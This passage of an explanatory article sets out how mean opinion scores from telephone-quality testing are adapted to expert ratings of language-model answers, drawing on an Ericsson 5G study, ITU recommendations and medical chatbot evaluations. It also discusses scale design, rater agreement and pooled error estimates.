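# Mean Opinion Scores for Expert Ratings of Language-Model Answers

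## What a mean opinion score is, with a first example

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of the ratings that several people give the same thing, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Telephone engineers devised it to measure sound quality, and it is still used mostly in speech research. According to *SpeechQualityLLM* (2025), a paper on assessing recordings automatically, MOS is still the main target when engineers tune a speech system. Some researchers now use the same method to measure the quality of large language models' answers. Experts in a subject, rather than listeners, rate each answer, and their ratings are averaged.

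If N experts each rate one answer, and rᵢ is the rating from expert number i, then

MOS = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ, summed over i = 1 to N.

A panel (the group of experts who rate the answers in one study) might give an answer ratings of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3. These add up to 20, so the mean opinion score (MOS) is 20 / 5 = 4.0. Researchers also use "MOS" for the mean of all the ratings that a panel gives one model over a whole set of questions, so readers have to check whether a score is for a single answer or a model.

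The values from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, which means that their order is certain, but the step from 2 to 3 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. A different panel or set of questions would have produced a somewhat different average. Careful authors therefore report the average with a confidence interval, an error margin computed from the spread and number of the observations.

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to whatever a user types. A computer can mark replies to multiple-choice questions against an answer key. Most questions people ask a doctor or an engineer have no key, because many differently worded answers may be right, and a correct answer may still leave out what the reader needed. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, give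 much the same reason for using human judges in medicine: tests with predefined answers do not fully capture whether a reply suits the situation or is useful in practice.

Counting shared words does not avoid the difficulty. Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, built a human-resources chatbot for the software company SAP and tried several models in it. One of their metrics was BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. LongT5, a small model they had trained on the company's own material, scored 0.41, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.28. A domain expert who rated 100 samples ranked the two the other way round, giving GPT-4 an average of 4.11 out of 5 for usability and LongT5 2.59. LongT5 tended to stay close to the reference wording, which BLEU rewards, while GPT-4 used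 its own phrasing. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), where agronomists rated the answers, the researchers expected low word-overlap scores from the outset because a reply can be phrased in so many ways.

### The Ericsson study

The running example is a small study from the telecom industry. In *Observations on LLMs for Telecom Domain*, Soman and Ranjani H G (2023), who both worked at the telecom equipment maker Ericsson, tested whether chatbots could answer questions about business wireless equipment. They tried general 5G questions, questions about product details, conversations in which the model had to remember earlier questions, and misspelled input. They computed a MOS only for the general 5G questions, because they thought judgments of those answers might be subjective and wanted numbers to support their own reading.

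There were four of these questions, given here in paraphrase:

- Q1: Which layers make up the 5G spectrum?
- Q2: Which architectures can a 5G network have?
- Q3: What is mid-band 5G good for?
- Q4: Can a single modem steer between LTE (4G) data networks or 5G network slices, which are separate virtual networks on shared equipment?

Soman and Ranjani H G gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and a model built on Meta's LLaMA. Every model received the same instructions, which asked for a short answer and told the model to admit when it did not know.

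Five experts then rated the sixteen answers independently. All had ten or more years in telecoms and had worked on AI applications for the industry. On their scale 1 stood for low relevance and 5 for high relevance, and the authors explain relevance, in a parenthesis, as technical correctness and completeness. Five experts and sixteen answers make 80 ratings, which the paper condenses into this table:

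| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | LLaMA-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (spectrum layers) | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Q2 (architectures) | 2.6 | 5 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Q3 (uses of mid-band) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Q4 (modem steering) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Average | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Each number in the four upper rows is the MOS of one answer. The 2.8 at the top left, for example, is the mean of five ratings that add up to 14. Each number in the bottom row is the MOS of a model, averaged over twenty ratings. With five raters, an answer's MOS can only move in steps of 0.2, so if one expert raises a rating by one point, the MOS rises from, say, 4.2 to 4.4. The individual ratings can be worked out for only two cells, both for GPT-4. Its 5 on Q2 means that all five experts gave it a 5, and its 4.8 on Q3 means that four gave it a 5 and one gave it a 4.

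In the bottom row of the table, GPT-4 has the highest MOS and LLaMA the lowest. The authors write that this holds consistently across the questions, but Bard ties with GPT-4 on Q4, and the LLaMA-based model beats GPT-3.5 on Q2, by 3 to 2.6. The authors' notes on the answers suggest that GPT-3.5 did badly on Q2 because it listed centralized, distributed and cloud-based radio networks, while the other three models named the standalone and non-standalone forms of 5G.

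Soman and Ranjani H G's notes on Q4 are harder to reconcile with the scores. They found that GPT-4 gave the right answer for the right reason and that Bard gave the right answer with an incorrect justification, yet the panel gave both an average of 4.2. GPT-3.5 and the LLaMA-based model made nearly the same mistake, confusing steering with being connected to more than one network at once, but their averages were 3.4 and 2.2. Perhaps the experts cared more about the conclusion than about the reasoning, or perhaps the wording of the answers swayed them, but we can't tell from the averages.

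The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.316. This agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The paper describes 0.316 as fair agreement. Evidently the experts often gave the same answer different scores, even though GPT-4 received a perfect score. The table has no confidence intervals.

Soman and Ranjani H G ran their experiments in March and April 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced all four they tested, so the scores don't show what a chatbot knows about 5G today. The study is useful here for its method. It is small enough to check by hand, and they call the result a MOS. They also report the score of every answer along with a measure of agreement, which many larger studies do not.

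### Other uses of the name

Few researchers use the name MOS when experts judge text. An earlier case than Ericsson's is a Persian reverse dictionary, a program that takes a description and returns the word for it. Malekzadeh, Gheibi and Mohades (2021), in *PREDICT*, built several versions with neural networks far smaller than a modern language model. For each description, a panel of 29 people rated the program's first three suggestions and the word given by a printed dictionary. Some of the program's suggestions scored higher than the dictionary's word. Each of the five values on the scale had a scale label, the words that tell a rater what a number stands for. The labels were "completely irrelevant", "slightly relevant", "surely relevant", "acceptable match" and "perfect match", and the researchers explained them beforehand with examples from real dictionaries.

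Before averaging the ratings, Malekzadeh and colleagues used a weighted form of kappa to measure how well each rater agreed with the others, and left out anyone whose average agreement was below 0.41. About 27 of the 29 raters usually remained. Removing dissenters makes a panel look more united than it was, but so few were removed that the scores probably changed little. Malekzadeh and colleagues describe the 29 raters as Persian linguistics experts, but some may have been students, because they thank students of linguistics and Persian literature at the University of Guilan in the acknowledgements for helping with the evaluation.

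The term MOS is more common in research on generated speech. Researchers there need to know whether the sentences make sense as well as whether they sound natural, so some compute a separate MOS for meaning. *Text-Free Prosody-Aware Generative Spoken Language Modeling* (2021) told raters to judge grammar and content from 1 to 5 and to ignore clarity and intonation. *Align-SLM* (2024) used a similar form that added relevance and coherence and labelled the scores Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor and Bad. In *A Variational Framework for Improving Naturalness in Generative Spoken Language Models* (2025), seven annotators rated each sample. The new system scored 3.45 ± 0.09 for meaningfulness (the ± gives the 95% confidence interval), and the simplest system it was compared with scored 3.24 ± 0.09. Real speech scored only 3.94 ± 0.08, so a score just under 4 can be about as good as anything in a particular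 test, even though the scale goes up to 5.

Two more recent papers use the term even more loosely. In *InteractiveOmni* (2025), human evaluators rated spoken conversations with a chatbot on what the paper calls a 1-5 MOS scale, giving a single rating for both speech and content. In *KnowVis* (2026), three annotators rated AI-generated images for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. They first worked independently, and the researchers then resolved the larger disagreements before computing the final MOS. The raters in both papers gave their impressions of speech or images, whereas the Ericsson panel had to decide whether a technical answer was correct.

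### "Likert" ratings

Researchers who do ask experts whether answers are correct mostly take the same average without calling it a MOS. They write that the experts used a "five-point Likert scale". The psychologist Rensis Likert introduced this kind of scale in 1932 to measure attitudes, by asking people how far they agreed with a series of statements. In papers on language models, the term now covers almost any form with five ordered options. Strictly, a Likert scale is the form on which a rater marks a rating, and a MOS is the average of several raters' ratings, so a paper can use both terms. *A Variational Framework* uses "five-point Likert scale" in the description of the test and "mean opinion score" in the results.

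The practice is common in medicine. Yang and colleagues reviewed 71 studies, published between 2023 and July 2025, in which people judged the reliability of language-model answers about health. Experts or other raters used a five-point Likert scale in 11 of the 26 clinical studies and 13 of the 45 public health studies, about a third of the total. These figures only count use of the scale, and some authors may have reported something other than a mean. By the review's figures, 47 of the 71 studies had five raters or fewer, so Ericsson's panel of five was not unusual.

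Babun and Oluş (2026), in *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, use a MOS without calling it one. In January 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 30 questions that patients ask about sedation. Ten anesthesiologists, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, rated all 90 answers from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (highly appropriate). The mean of the ten ratings was the main measure of each answer's quality. Gemini averaged 4.73, Copilot 4.01 and ChatGPT 2.89. Babun and Oluş acknowledge that such ratings are ordinal, but argue that averaging over many raters brings them close enough to a scale with equal steps.

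Researchers in other fields do much the same. In *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (2024), specialists in atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films, rated answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The overall quality score was 3.7, but individual experts' averages ranged from 3.2 to 4.1. In *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, a study of chatbots for emotional support, eight experts rated all 490 responses, some of them from professional counselors. The paper gives the mean ratings with 95% confidence intervals and the agreement between the experts, which is much more detail than the Ericsson table provides.

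Some mean opinion scores are averages over answers that only one or two people rated, so they reflect only those people's views of the model. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated text that a language model had extracted from court judgments, and the model averaged 4.84 for legal language. Both annotators rated the text from only 20 of the 50 judgments. The SAP chatbot's scores came from a single expert.

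The word "Likert" can also describe a procedure that doesn't average scores across raters. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots as Sources of Implant Dentistry Information for the Public*, two consultants scored 180 chatbot responses on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", although there was no statement to agree with. "Strongly disagree" meant that the response was entirely incorrect or irrelevant. When their scores differed, the consultants discussed the response until they agreed on one score, so the final ratings are not mean opinion scores.

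## The telephone-quality tests behind the method

Averaging the ratings is the last and easiest step of a procedure that telephone engineers developed to find out what callers think of a line. The procedure relies on people because instruments can measure the noise on a circuit but not how pleasant it is to talk over. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets standards for telephone and radio networks, describes the procedure in a series of documents called Recommendations. The central one is P.800, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), which replaced P.80 and is still in force.

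P.800 covers conversation tests, in which two people talk over a circuit and then rate it, and listening tests, in which people rate recordings. An expert who reads a chatbot's finished answer is in much the same position as a listener, so the listening test is the closer model.

### A listening test step by step

Suppose a telephone company wants to compare several methods of compressing speech. Engineers call each circuit or setting under test a condition, and they want one score for each.

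The engineers first record men and women reading short, simple sentences aloud. Each sentence lasts two or three seconds and is unrelated in meaning to the next. The recording room must have a volume of 30 to 120 cubic metres, a reverberation time under half a second, and background noise below 30 decibels. The engineers then pass the recordings through every condition. Because all the sentences are about equally easy, differences in the ratings should come from the line and not from the words. In a test of language models, by contrast, raters judge the words themselves, and some questions are much harder than others.

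The listeners sit in a quiet room. Under the ITU's Absolute Category Rating (ACR) procedure, they judge each speech sample on its own, without hearing the original recording, and rate its quality as Excellent (5), Good (4), Fair (3), Poor (2) or Bad (1). After a few practice samples, they hear the rest in random order, since a mediocre sample may sound better after a bad one than after a good one. Sessions are short so that listeners don't get tired.

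Every experiment also includes reference conditions, which are samples of known quality. Engineers usually make them with a modulated noise reference unit, a device that adds noise in proportion to the strength of the speech. They set the ratio of speech to noise in decibels, so another laboratory can reproduce the same distortion. ITU's *Telephone Transmission Quality* (1989), a volume of the older standards, includes a Recommendation on the device.

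Suppose a compression method scores 3.6 in one laboratory and 3.1 in another. If reference speech at a ratio of 20 decibels also scores 3.6 in the first and 3.1 in the second, then both laboratories found the method about as good as that reference speech, and their listeners just used the scale differently.

Finally, the engineers compute the mean rating for each condition and carry out an analysis of variance. This divides the variation in the ratings among sources such as the conditions, the talkers and the listeners, and leaves a remainder that none of them explains. If the conditions account for far more variation than we would expect from the remainder alone, they probably differ in quality.

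### The practice in 1988

P.800 gives little explanation of why a test needs so many precautions. An older supplement describes in detail how laboratories worked and gives many of their reasons. ITU's committee for telephone standards, then known by its French initials, CCITT, issued it in 1988 with that year's Recommendations. The CCITT published supplements for information only, so laboratories did not have to follow this one.

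The supplement already uses the term "mean opinion score" for the mean of the votes on one circuit condition. Votes ran from 4 for the best label to 0 for the worst, so readers must add one point to an old score before comparing it with a modern one. In one common kind of listening test, people judged how much effort it took to understand the sentences. The top label was "Complete relaxation possible; no effort required". The heading above the labels specified that this meant the effort of understanding the sentences. The CCITT considered the heading particularly important because people could seriously misunderstand the rest without it.

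Laboratories distributed the samples among the listeners with a plan called a graeco-latin square. A very small one, for three listeners, three circuits (A, B and C) and three lists of sentences (1, 2 and 3), looks like this:

| | Heard first | Heard second | Heard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 |
| Listener 2 | B3 | C1 | A2 |
| Listener 3 | C2 | A3 | B1 |

Every listener hears every circuit, and each circuit comes up once in each position and once with each list. If listener 2 consistently scores lower than the others, that lowers the scores of all three circuits equally. The same is true if list 3 is hard to follow.

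Trying every circuit with every list on every listener would take 27 runs instead of nine. It would also break another of the CCITT's rules, that nobody should hear the same sentence twice in an experiment, because a familiar sentence takes less effort to understand. The Ericsson study has a balanced design, in which every expert rates every model's answer to every question, so differences in how severely the experts rate don't affect the comparison between models. However, each expert read four answers to the same question, and someone who has just read a thorough answer will more easily notice what the next one leaves out.

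British Telecom used similar squares for conversation tests. Two people sat in separate soundproof cabinets with identical sets of six pictures, which each ranked for display in a public place. They telephoned each other to agree on a single ranking, then rated the connection independently on forms with no code that might identify the circuit. Precision was very low with fewer than eight pairs of people and eight circuits. British Telecom recommended 13 of each rather than 12, because a 13-by-13 square can also balance other factors, such as who places the call, and there is no simple way to build a 12-by-12 square that does. Every pair had a preliminary conversation over the same circuit before the ones that counted, partly to steady their standards of judgment.

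The CCITT worried most about those standards. It warned that the range of quality in a test strongly influences how people judge each sample, an "enhancement" effect now usually called a range effect. Laboratories therefore had to avoid using too many bad circuits in a listening test and to include an "anchor", a good circuit at a good volume, in every run. In conversation tests, everyone had to experience at least one very good circuit, one near the average and one very poor one. If the circuits under study did not cover that range, the engineers added others solely to fill it.

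Researchers who compare chatbots rarely choose their samples this way. They test the models that interest them, so the range of quality depends on those models.

### Ordinary listeners and expert raters

Under P.800, engineers draw listeners at random from ordinary telephone users, excluding people who work on assessing telephone circuits. The 1988 supplement has the same exclusion for conversation tests, and rules out anyone who has taken part in any such test in the past six months or in a conversation test in the past year.

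The score is meant to estimate what callers in general think, and specialists are not typical callers. People who listen to damaged speech for a living may notice faults that customers never hear, or may have grown used to faults that customers dislike. In practice, laboratories used the people available. British Telecom drew its subjects at random from the staff of its own research centre, who were unlikely to be typical callers either.

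An expert panel reverses the ITU's rule of excluding specialists. Judging technical correctness requires experts, because most phone users could not have told that Bard's justification on the modem question was wrong. But the same experts often also judge whether an answer is clear or useful, and the ITU's reason for excluding specialists still applies to those judgments. The anesthesiologists in Babun and Oluş's study already know how sedation works, so they may find a sentence clear that would confuse a patient.

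The type of expertise also matters. The ITU excludes people who know about the equipment under test, but not people who know about the subjects mentioned in the test sentences. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot study would be to exclude people who build or evaluate chatbots and keep specialists in the subject. The Ericsson raters were experts in the subject and also had a background in AI applications. They may have had firm expectations of what a language model can do, and a telecom engineer without a background in AI might have rated the answers differently.

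Although ITU sometimes prefers ordinary listeners, it always prefers experts in its general guidance on assessing sound quality, which was written for broadcasting (ITU, 2003). These experts are skilled at listening and can hear faults that other people miss. But they are still reporting how something sounds, whereas a doctor checking a dose is judging whether it is correct.

Replacing the telephone tests' ordinary users with experts is easier than replacing the random draw of participants. Researchers usually recruit the experts they can reach, who may have the same employer or similar training. A confidence interval computed from their ratings accounts for chance variation among similar experts, but not for the views of experts the researchers couldn't recruit.

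### One error estimate for the whole test

ITU advises in P.800 against computing a separate standard deviation for each condition. (The standard deviation measures how widely a set of ratings spreads around its mean.) This may seem odd, since many papers on language models print one beside every average. A small invented example shows the sense of it. Four listeners rate three circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
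|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Listener 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Listener 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Listener 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

All four listeners rated A exactly one point above B. The ratings for A run from 3 to 5 and overlap with those for B, which run from 2 to 4, and each set has a standard deviation of 0.82. Someone who saw only the means and standard deviations might therefore doubt that A is better. Most of the spread comes from listener 1 being lenient and listener 4 being severe, not from the circuits.

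An analysis of variance separates the two. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + effect of the circuit + effect of the listener + remainder

Here the squares of the twelve remainders add up to 0.667. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6, the number of independent remainders, gives a pooled variance of 0.111 for the whole test. The standard error of the difference between two circuits, which is the typical size of the chance error in it, is then

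√(2 × 0.111 / 4) = 0.24.

Computed from the separate standard deviations, as if different people had rated A and B, it would be

√(0.667 / 4 + 0.667 / 4) = 0.58.

A and B differ by one point with either the pooled or the separate estimates. That difference is more than four times its standard error with the pooled estimate, but less than twice its standard error with the separate ones.

Pooling also helps when a condition has only a few ratings, because a standard deviation from four or five numbers is very uncertain. In the Ericsson study, all five experts gave GPT-4's answer on network architectures a 5. The standard deviation of those ratings is zero, so an error margin computed from them would also be zero, even though another expert might have given the answer a 4. A pooled estimate avoids this by using all 80 ratings. Soman and Ranjani H G could have calculated one because every expert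 rated every answer, but readers can't do so from the published averages.

The method assumes that, after adjusting for differences in listeners' severity, the ratings vary about equally in every condition. This is only roughly true on a five-point scale, where ratings near the top or bottom have less room to vary, and it is more doubtful for expert judgments. If the experts agree about fifteen answers and split over the sixteenth, a single pooled estimate of the variation spreads that disagreement over all sixteen. The split may be the most useful part of the data, because some of the experts may have noticed an error. A study of language models can reasonably use the pooled estimate to compare models and still publish the ratings of each answer.

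### Scores from separate tests

ITU Recommendation P.800.2, *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016), adds that researchers should not directly compare mean opinion scores from separate experiments unless they designed the experiments for that purpose. Even then, they should check statistically that the comparison is valid.

The enhancement effect is one reason. Another ITU supplement in the 1988 volume, about predicting scores from measurements of the line, illustrates the effect's size with a circuit that scores almost 4, the top of the old scale, when it is the best in its test. The same circuit would score about 3.5 if the test also contained one as good as the best that British Telecom customers normally got, and perhaps 3 beside a practically perfect one. That drop of almost a point, with no change in the circuit itself, is larger than GPT-4's half-point lead over Bard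 in the Ericsson table.

The same rule applies to the studies described so far. Gemini's 4.73 in Babun and Oluş's study is higher than GPT-4's 4.6 in Ericsson's, but the scores don't show which model is better, because the two panels rated answers on different subjects, by different criteria and alongside different competing answers. The rule also applies to comparisons over time. If a company's chatbot scored 3.9 with one panel last year and 4.2 with another this year, the score may have risen because the new panel was more lenient or because the other answers in the test were worse.

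Rankings may carry over from one group of raters to another better than scores do. The engineers behind the 1988 prediction model believed that circuits would keep roughly the same relative standing with other groups of people, even where the absolute scores differed, but they added that nobody had fully established this. For language models, the assumption would be safer between two panels of similar specialists than between specialists and the general public.

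To compare results from different experiments precisely, telephone laboratories repeated several standard circuits in each one. Chatbot researchers could do the same by giving every new panel the same set of answers. The dictionary words in Malekzadeh and colleagues' study and the real speech in *A Variational Framework* serve a similar purpose, but only within a single test. Comparing scores between two tests would require both panels to rate the same reference samples.

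P.800.2 also sets out the minimum information that should accompany a mean opinion score so that readers can interpret it correctly, according to its summary (ITU, 2016). Fora Soft, a video-software company, sums up the list as the test method, the scale, the panel and the conditions. A bare "MOS: 4.6" in a product announcement would not meet this standard. The Ericsson paper meets it fairly well, since it gives the questions, the number and background of the experts, and the ends of the scale.

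The name of the score can include some of this information. In Recommendation P.800.1, *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016), ITU asks engineers to show in the name whether a score is for listening, talking or conversation, and whether it came from people or from a model. For example, MOS-LQS is listening quality as people rated it, and MOS-LQO is a program's estimate of it. Such estimates were already common in the 1980s. In British experiments with 680 conversations over lines that were alike in both directions, a program called CATNAP83 predicted conversation scores with a typical error of 0.26 points on the 0–4 scale.

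Language-model researchers have no such convention. Even a plain label such as "mean expert rating of correctness, per model" would prevent some confusion.

### Opinion and fact

The two kinds of test differ most in what raters judge. ITU P.800.2 treats quality as a matter of opinion, on which no rater is right or wrong. If nine people find a telephone line excellent and one finds it bad, the line does sound bad to that person, and the average should reflect that. An expert who rates whether an answer is correct is usually judging a matter of fact, and can be wrong about it.

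Suppose a chatbot's answer about a drug gives a maximum dose that used to be right but is now too high. Nine of ten doctors learned the old figure and give the answer a 5. The tenth has read the new guideline and gives it a 1. The mean opinion score is (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6, which accurately summarizes the doctors' opinions but is badly misleading as a measure of whether the answer is correct. The doctor who looks like an outlier is the only one who judged the dose by the current guideline.

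A larger panel would not help. Let μ be the mean rating that all the experts who might have been on the panel would give, and let T be the rating that the answer deserves on the facts. Then

panel mean − T = (panel mean − μ) + (μ − T).

The first bracket is the error due to which experts happened to be chosen, and it shrinks as the panel grows. The second is the error the experts share, which stays the same whatever the size of the panel. With a hundred doctors, ninety of them working from the old guideline, the score would still be 4.6, but its confidence interval would be narrower. In a telephone test, engineers want to know μ itself, the average opinion of users, so there is no second bracket. A mean of expert verdicts is supposed to estimate what is true, and it does so only as far as the experts' mistakes are independent and cancel out.

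The method is still useful for text. Whether an answer is relevant, clear and useful is largely a matter of opinion, so a mean opinion score works as designed for these qualities, provided that the raters resemble the people who will read the answers. Correctness is not always clear-cut either. Doctors with the same facts may disagree about the best advice, and then the average at least shows which way professional opinion leans. But some questions, such as whether a modem can steer between network slices, have factual answers that can be checked without averaging opinions.

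Using one scale for both questions of fact and readers' preferences causes problems. Ericsson's scale did this by rating correctness and completeness together. Correctness is mostly a question of fact, but how complete an answer should be depends on the reader.

The CCITT had a similar problem with a three-point scale on which listeners could call an echo objectionable, detectable or not detectable. Scoring these as 2, 1 and 0 and averaging them was possible but often unsatisfactory, because hearing an echo and minding it are different kinds of response and may vary in different ways. The 1988 supplement recommends separately analysing the proportion of people who hear the echo and the proportion who object to it. Researchers could likewise report how many experts found an error in a chatbot's answer and, separately, how useful readers found the answer.

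ITU has begun to write rules for text, and so far they follow the telephone tradition. Under ITU's *Subjective quality evaluation of text-based chatbots* (Recommendation P.852, 2022), participants carry out a realistic task with a chatbot and then fill in questionnaires. ITU (2022) lists the information provided by the system among the important aspects of quality, along with overall impression and acceptability. But the questionnaires record what users think of that information, so a user satisfied with a false answer would presumably rate it highly.

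The ITU is still preparing a Recommendation specifically for text written by large language models. *Subjective evaluation of text quality in passive applications* is due in December 2027, with support from Amazon, Alibaba, the Technical University of Berlin and Sweden's Blekinge Institute of Technology. Until then, researchers who ask experts to rate such text choose for themselves what to keep from the telephone tests.

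### What studies of language models keep

Researchers usually keep the parts of the telephone-quality tests that take little effort and drop most of those that would let a reader relate the score to anything outside the study.

| Safeguard in the telephone tests | Usual practice when experts rate language models |
|---|---|
| Every rater judges every condition | Common in small studies, including Ericsson's and Babun and Oluş's |
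| Raters work independently and do not know the source | Common, though not universal; Babun and Oluş hid the chatbots' names |
| Random order | Easy to arrange for text, but papers do not always mention it |
| A label for each point on the scale | Varies; some forms explain only the two ends |
| Practice samples | Uncommon; Malekzadeh and colleagues explained their labels with examples |
| Raters drawn at random from ordinary users | Dropped, on purpose where correctness is at stake |
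| A planned range of quality | Mostly dropped |
| Reference conditions | Mostly dropped |
| Analysis of variance | Often replaced by separate standard deviations, or by averages alone |

Some of these omissions do little harm. Text does not need a soundproof room, and an expert can reread an answer, whereas a listener hears a sample once. Dropping the reference conditions is more serious, but they would be easy to restore. Researchers could mix a few prepared answers in with the models' answers without telling the panel. One might be an answer that a specialist wrote and others checked, and another the same answer with one factual error inserted. The checked answer would show how high a good answer scores with this panel. The altered one would test the experts, which telephone engineers never had to do with their listeners. If it scored nearly as high as the original, the panel would have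 missed the error, and its high ratings for the models would be weak evidence that their answers were correct.

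## The question, the scale and the panel

An expert who is asked to rate only relevance may notice an error in an answer and still give the answer a high rating. So before researchers choose a scale or recruit a panel, they have to decide what the experts should judge.

### What the experts judge

An answer is relevant if it addresses the question, correct if its statements are true, complete if it leaves out nothing the reader needs, and useful if the reader can do something with it. An answer can have any of these properties without the others. Soman and Ranjani H G found several such cases in Ericsson's product questions, which the panel did not rate. When they asked for a router's operating conditions, all four models gave the right kind of information, such as temperature ranges, but got the ranges wrong. When they asked for a comparison of two routers, Bard produced a table of 12 specifications.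 They thought a table was a useful format, but four of its rows had nothing to do with these products and none of the other eight was correct.

For another product question, they calculated accuracy and completeness separately. The question asked for the company's ruggedized routers, of which there were eight.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 37.5% |
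| Bard | 100% | 37.5% |
| LLaMA-based model | 0% | 0% |

A buyer could trust every name on GPT-3.5's list but would miss half of the range. A single rating for the whole answer would not have shown this.

The panel's scale for the general 5G questions merged the two properties, which hid a difference between answers to the modem question (Q4). Bard and GPT-4 both scored 4.2, although only GPT-4 justified its answer correctly. Bard described being connected to LTE and 5G at the same time, which is different from steering between them.

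Separate ratings might have looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Correctness | Completeness | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Bard | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

An engineer about to set up a modem would be better off with GPT-4's answer, because they could fill its gap with a follow-up question but would have no reason to suspect the mistake in Bard's. The experts' views may have been quite different, but a separate rating for correctness would at least have shown whether they marked Bard down for its mistake.

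Completeness was also hard to judge in this study because the models had instructions to keep their answers short, so each expert had to decide how much a short answer should contain.

In *ChatGPT* (Rogasch, Metzger and colleagues, 2023), three nuclear-medicine physicians at the Charité hospital in Berlin rated ChatGPT's responses to 25 tasks about PET/CT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer to find tumors. The tasks were 13 common patient questions, six scan reports to explain and six follow-up questions about those reports. The physicians separately rated appropriateness, meaning whether a response met the standard of information that hospital staff give, and helpfulness, meaning whether it was likely to answer the patient's question.

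The appropriateness and helpfulness ratings differed for six of the 25 tasks, and neither was always higher. One follow-up question asked for the stage of a patient's lymphoma, which the report did not state but a physician could have worked out from it. ChatGPT offered two possible stages, one of them correct. The physicians rated this answer "quite inappropriate" but "quite helpful". With a single rating, they would have had to choose one of these judgments or settle on something in between.

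In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), counseling experts in Japan read 18 simulated sessions in which language models played both counselor and client. The sessions drew on motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The experts gave five ratings per reading: empathy, partnership, how well the counselor encouraged talk of change, how well it dealt with the client's arguments against change, and overall quality. When GPT-4-turbo followed a structured set of instructions instead of a minimal one, it got higher ratings on everything except dealing with arguments against change, where the difference remained uncertain. The overall rating alone would have hidden that exception, but collecting the extra detail took a lot of work, with 810 ratings in total.

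Researchers also choose which answers the panel sees. For *An Assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.0 Responses to Scoliosis FAQs*, Vu-Han, Regényi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 250 questions about the spinal condition from 17 medical websites, cut them to ten, and put each one to each model once. But a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time, and a panel that reads one response per question can't measure that variation, however many experts it has. Rogasch and colleagues generated three responses to every task, and for four of the 25 tasks the responses differed in ways that mattered to the patient's question.

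### Words for the numbers

The simplest scale labels only its ends. Ericsson's experts, for example, had to decide for themselves what 2, 3 and 4 meant. Two experts might agree that an answer is true but covers only half the subject, yet one might give it a 3 and the other a 4 because they interpret the scale differently.

*General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (ITU, 2019) warns that labels between the two ends of a scale may introduce bias, and suggests that numbers alone may help when people compare tests written in different languages. But it then requires the analyst to rescale each listener's scores to a common average and spread, which studies of language models rarely do. Leaving out the middle labels also suits ratings of sound better than ratings of factual accuracy, because two experts who find the same wrong dose should take the same number of points off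 the answer.

Labels that describe what the expert has found make this more likely. For Rogasch and colleagues' physicians, appropriateness had four values:

- 1: the response meets the standards of the department's staff
- 2: minor aspects are incorrect or inconsistent
- 3: relevant aspects are inconsistent
- 4: major aspects are incorrect, and the response is potentially harmful

Two physicians who notice the same error now only have to agree on how serious it is. However, the description of value 3 includes inconsistency but not error, so it is unclear how to rate a plain error of medium importance.

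Raters can disagree even when every point on the scale has a label. In the scoliosis study, six spine surgeons also used four labelled values, which described how much a clinician would need to add. A 1 was an excellent response that needed no clarification, a 2 was satisfactory with minimal clarification, a 3 was satisfactory with moderate clarification, and a 4 was unsatisfactory and needed substantial clarification. Vu-Han and colleagues measured the surgeons' agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The surgeons' ICC was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

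Vu-Han and colleagues offer two explanations. The scale may have left too much room for interpretation, or surgeons may really differ about what makes an adequate explanation for a patient. Both could apply to their first question, "What is scoliosis?" The two chatbots described a sideways curve of the spine, and the authors fault them for not mentioning that the condition is three-dimensional. A surgeon who thinks patients need to know that will ask for more clarification than one who thinks a sideways curve is a good enough start. Surgeons may also draw the line between "minimal" and "moderate" in different places. A third possible reason is that the answers were similar in quality, as they probably were, since the typical rating was a 2 or a 3 for both chatbots. An ICC falls when the answers differ little from one another.

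Some scales describe every point in detail but put several properties into each description. Puerto Nino, Garcia Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT provide high-quality patient information on male lower urinary tract symptoms*, used one called the General Quality Score to rate ChatGPT's answers to 88 questions about an enlarged prostate. Three of its five values, in shortened form, are:

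| Rating | Truthfulness | Relevance | Structure | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False or misleading | Does not answer the question, or has no benefit for patients | Disorganized | At least 90% jargon, or incomprehensible |
| 3 | Adequate, but may lack detail | Partly answers the question | Semi-organized | Less than 50% jargon |
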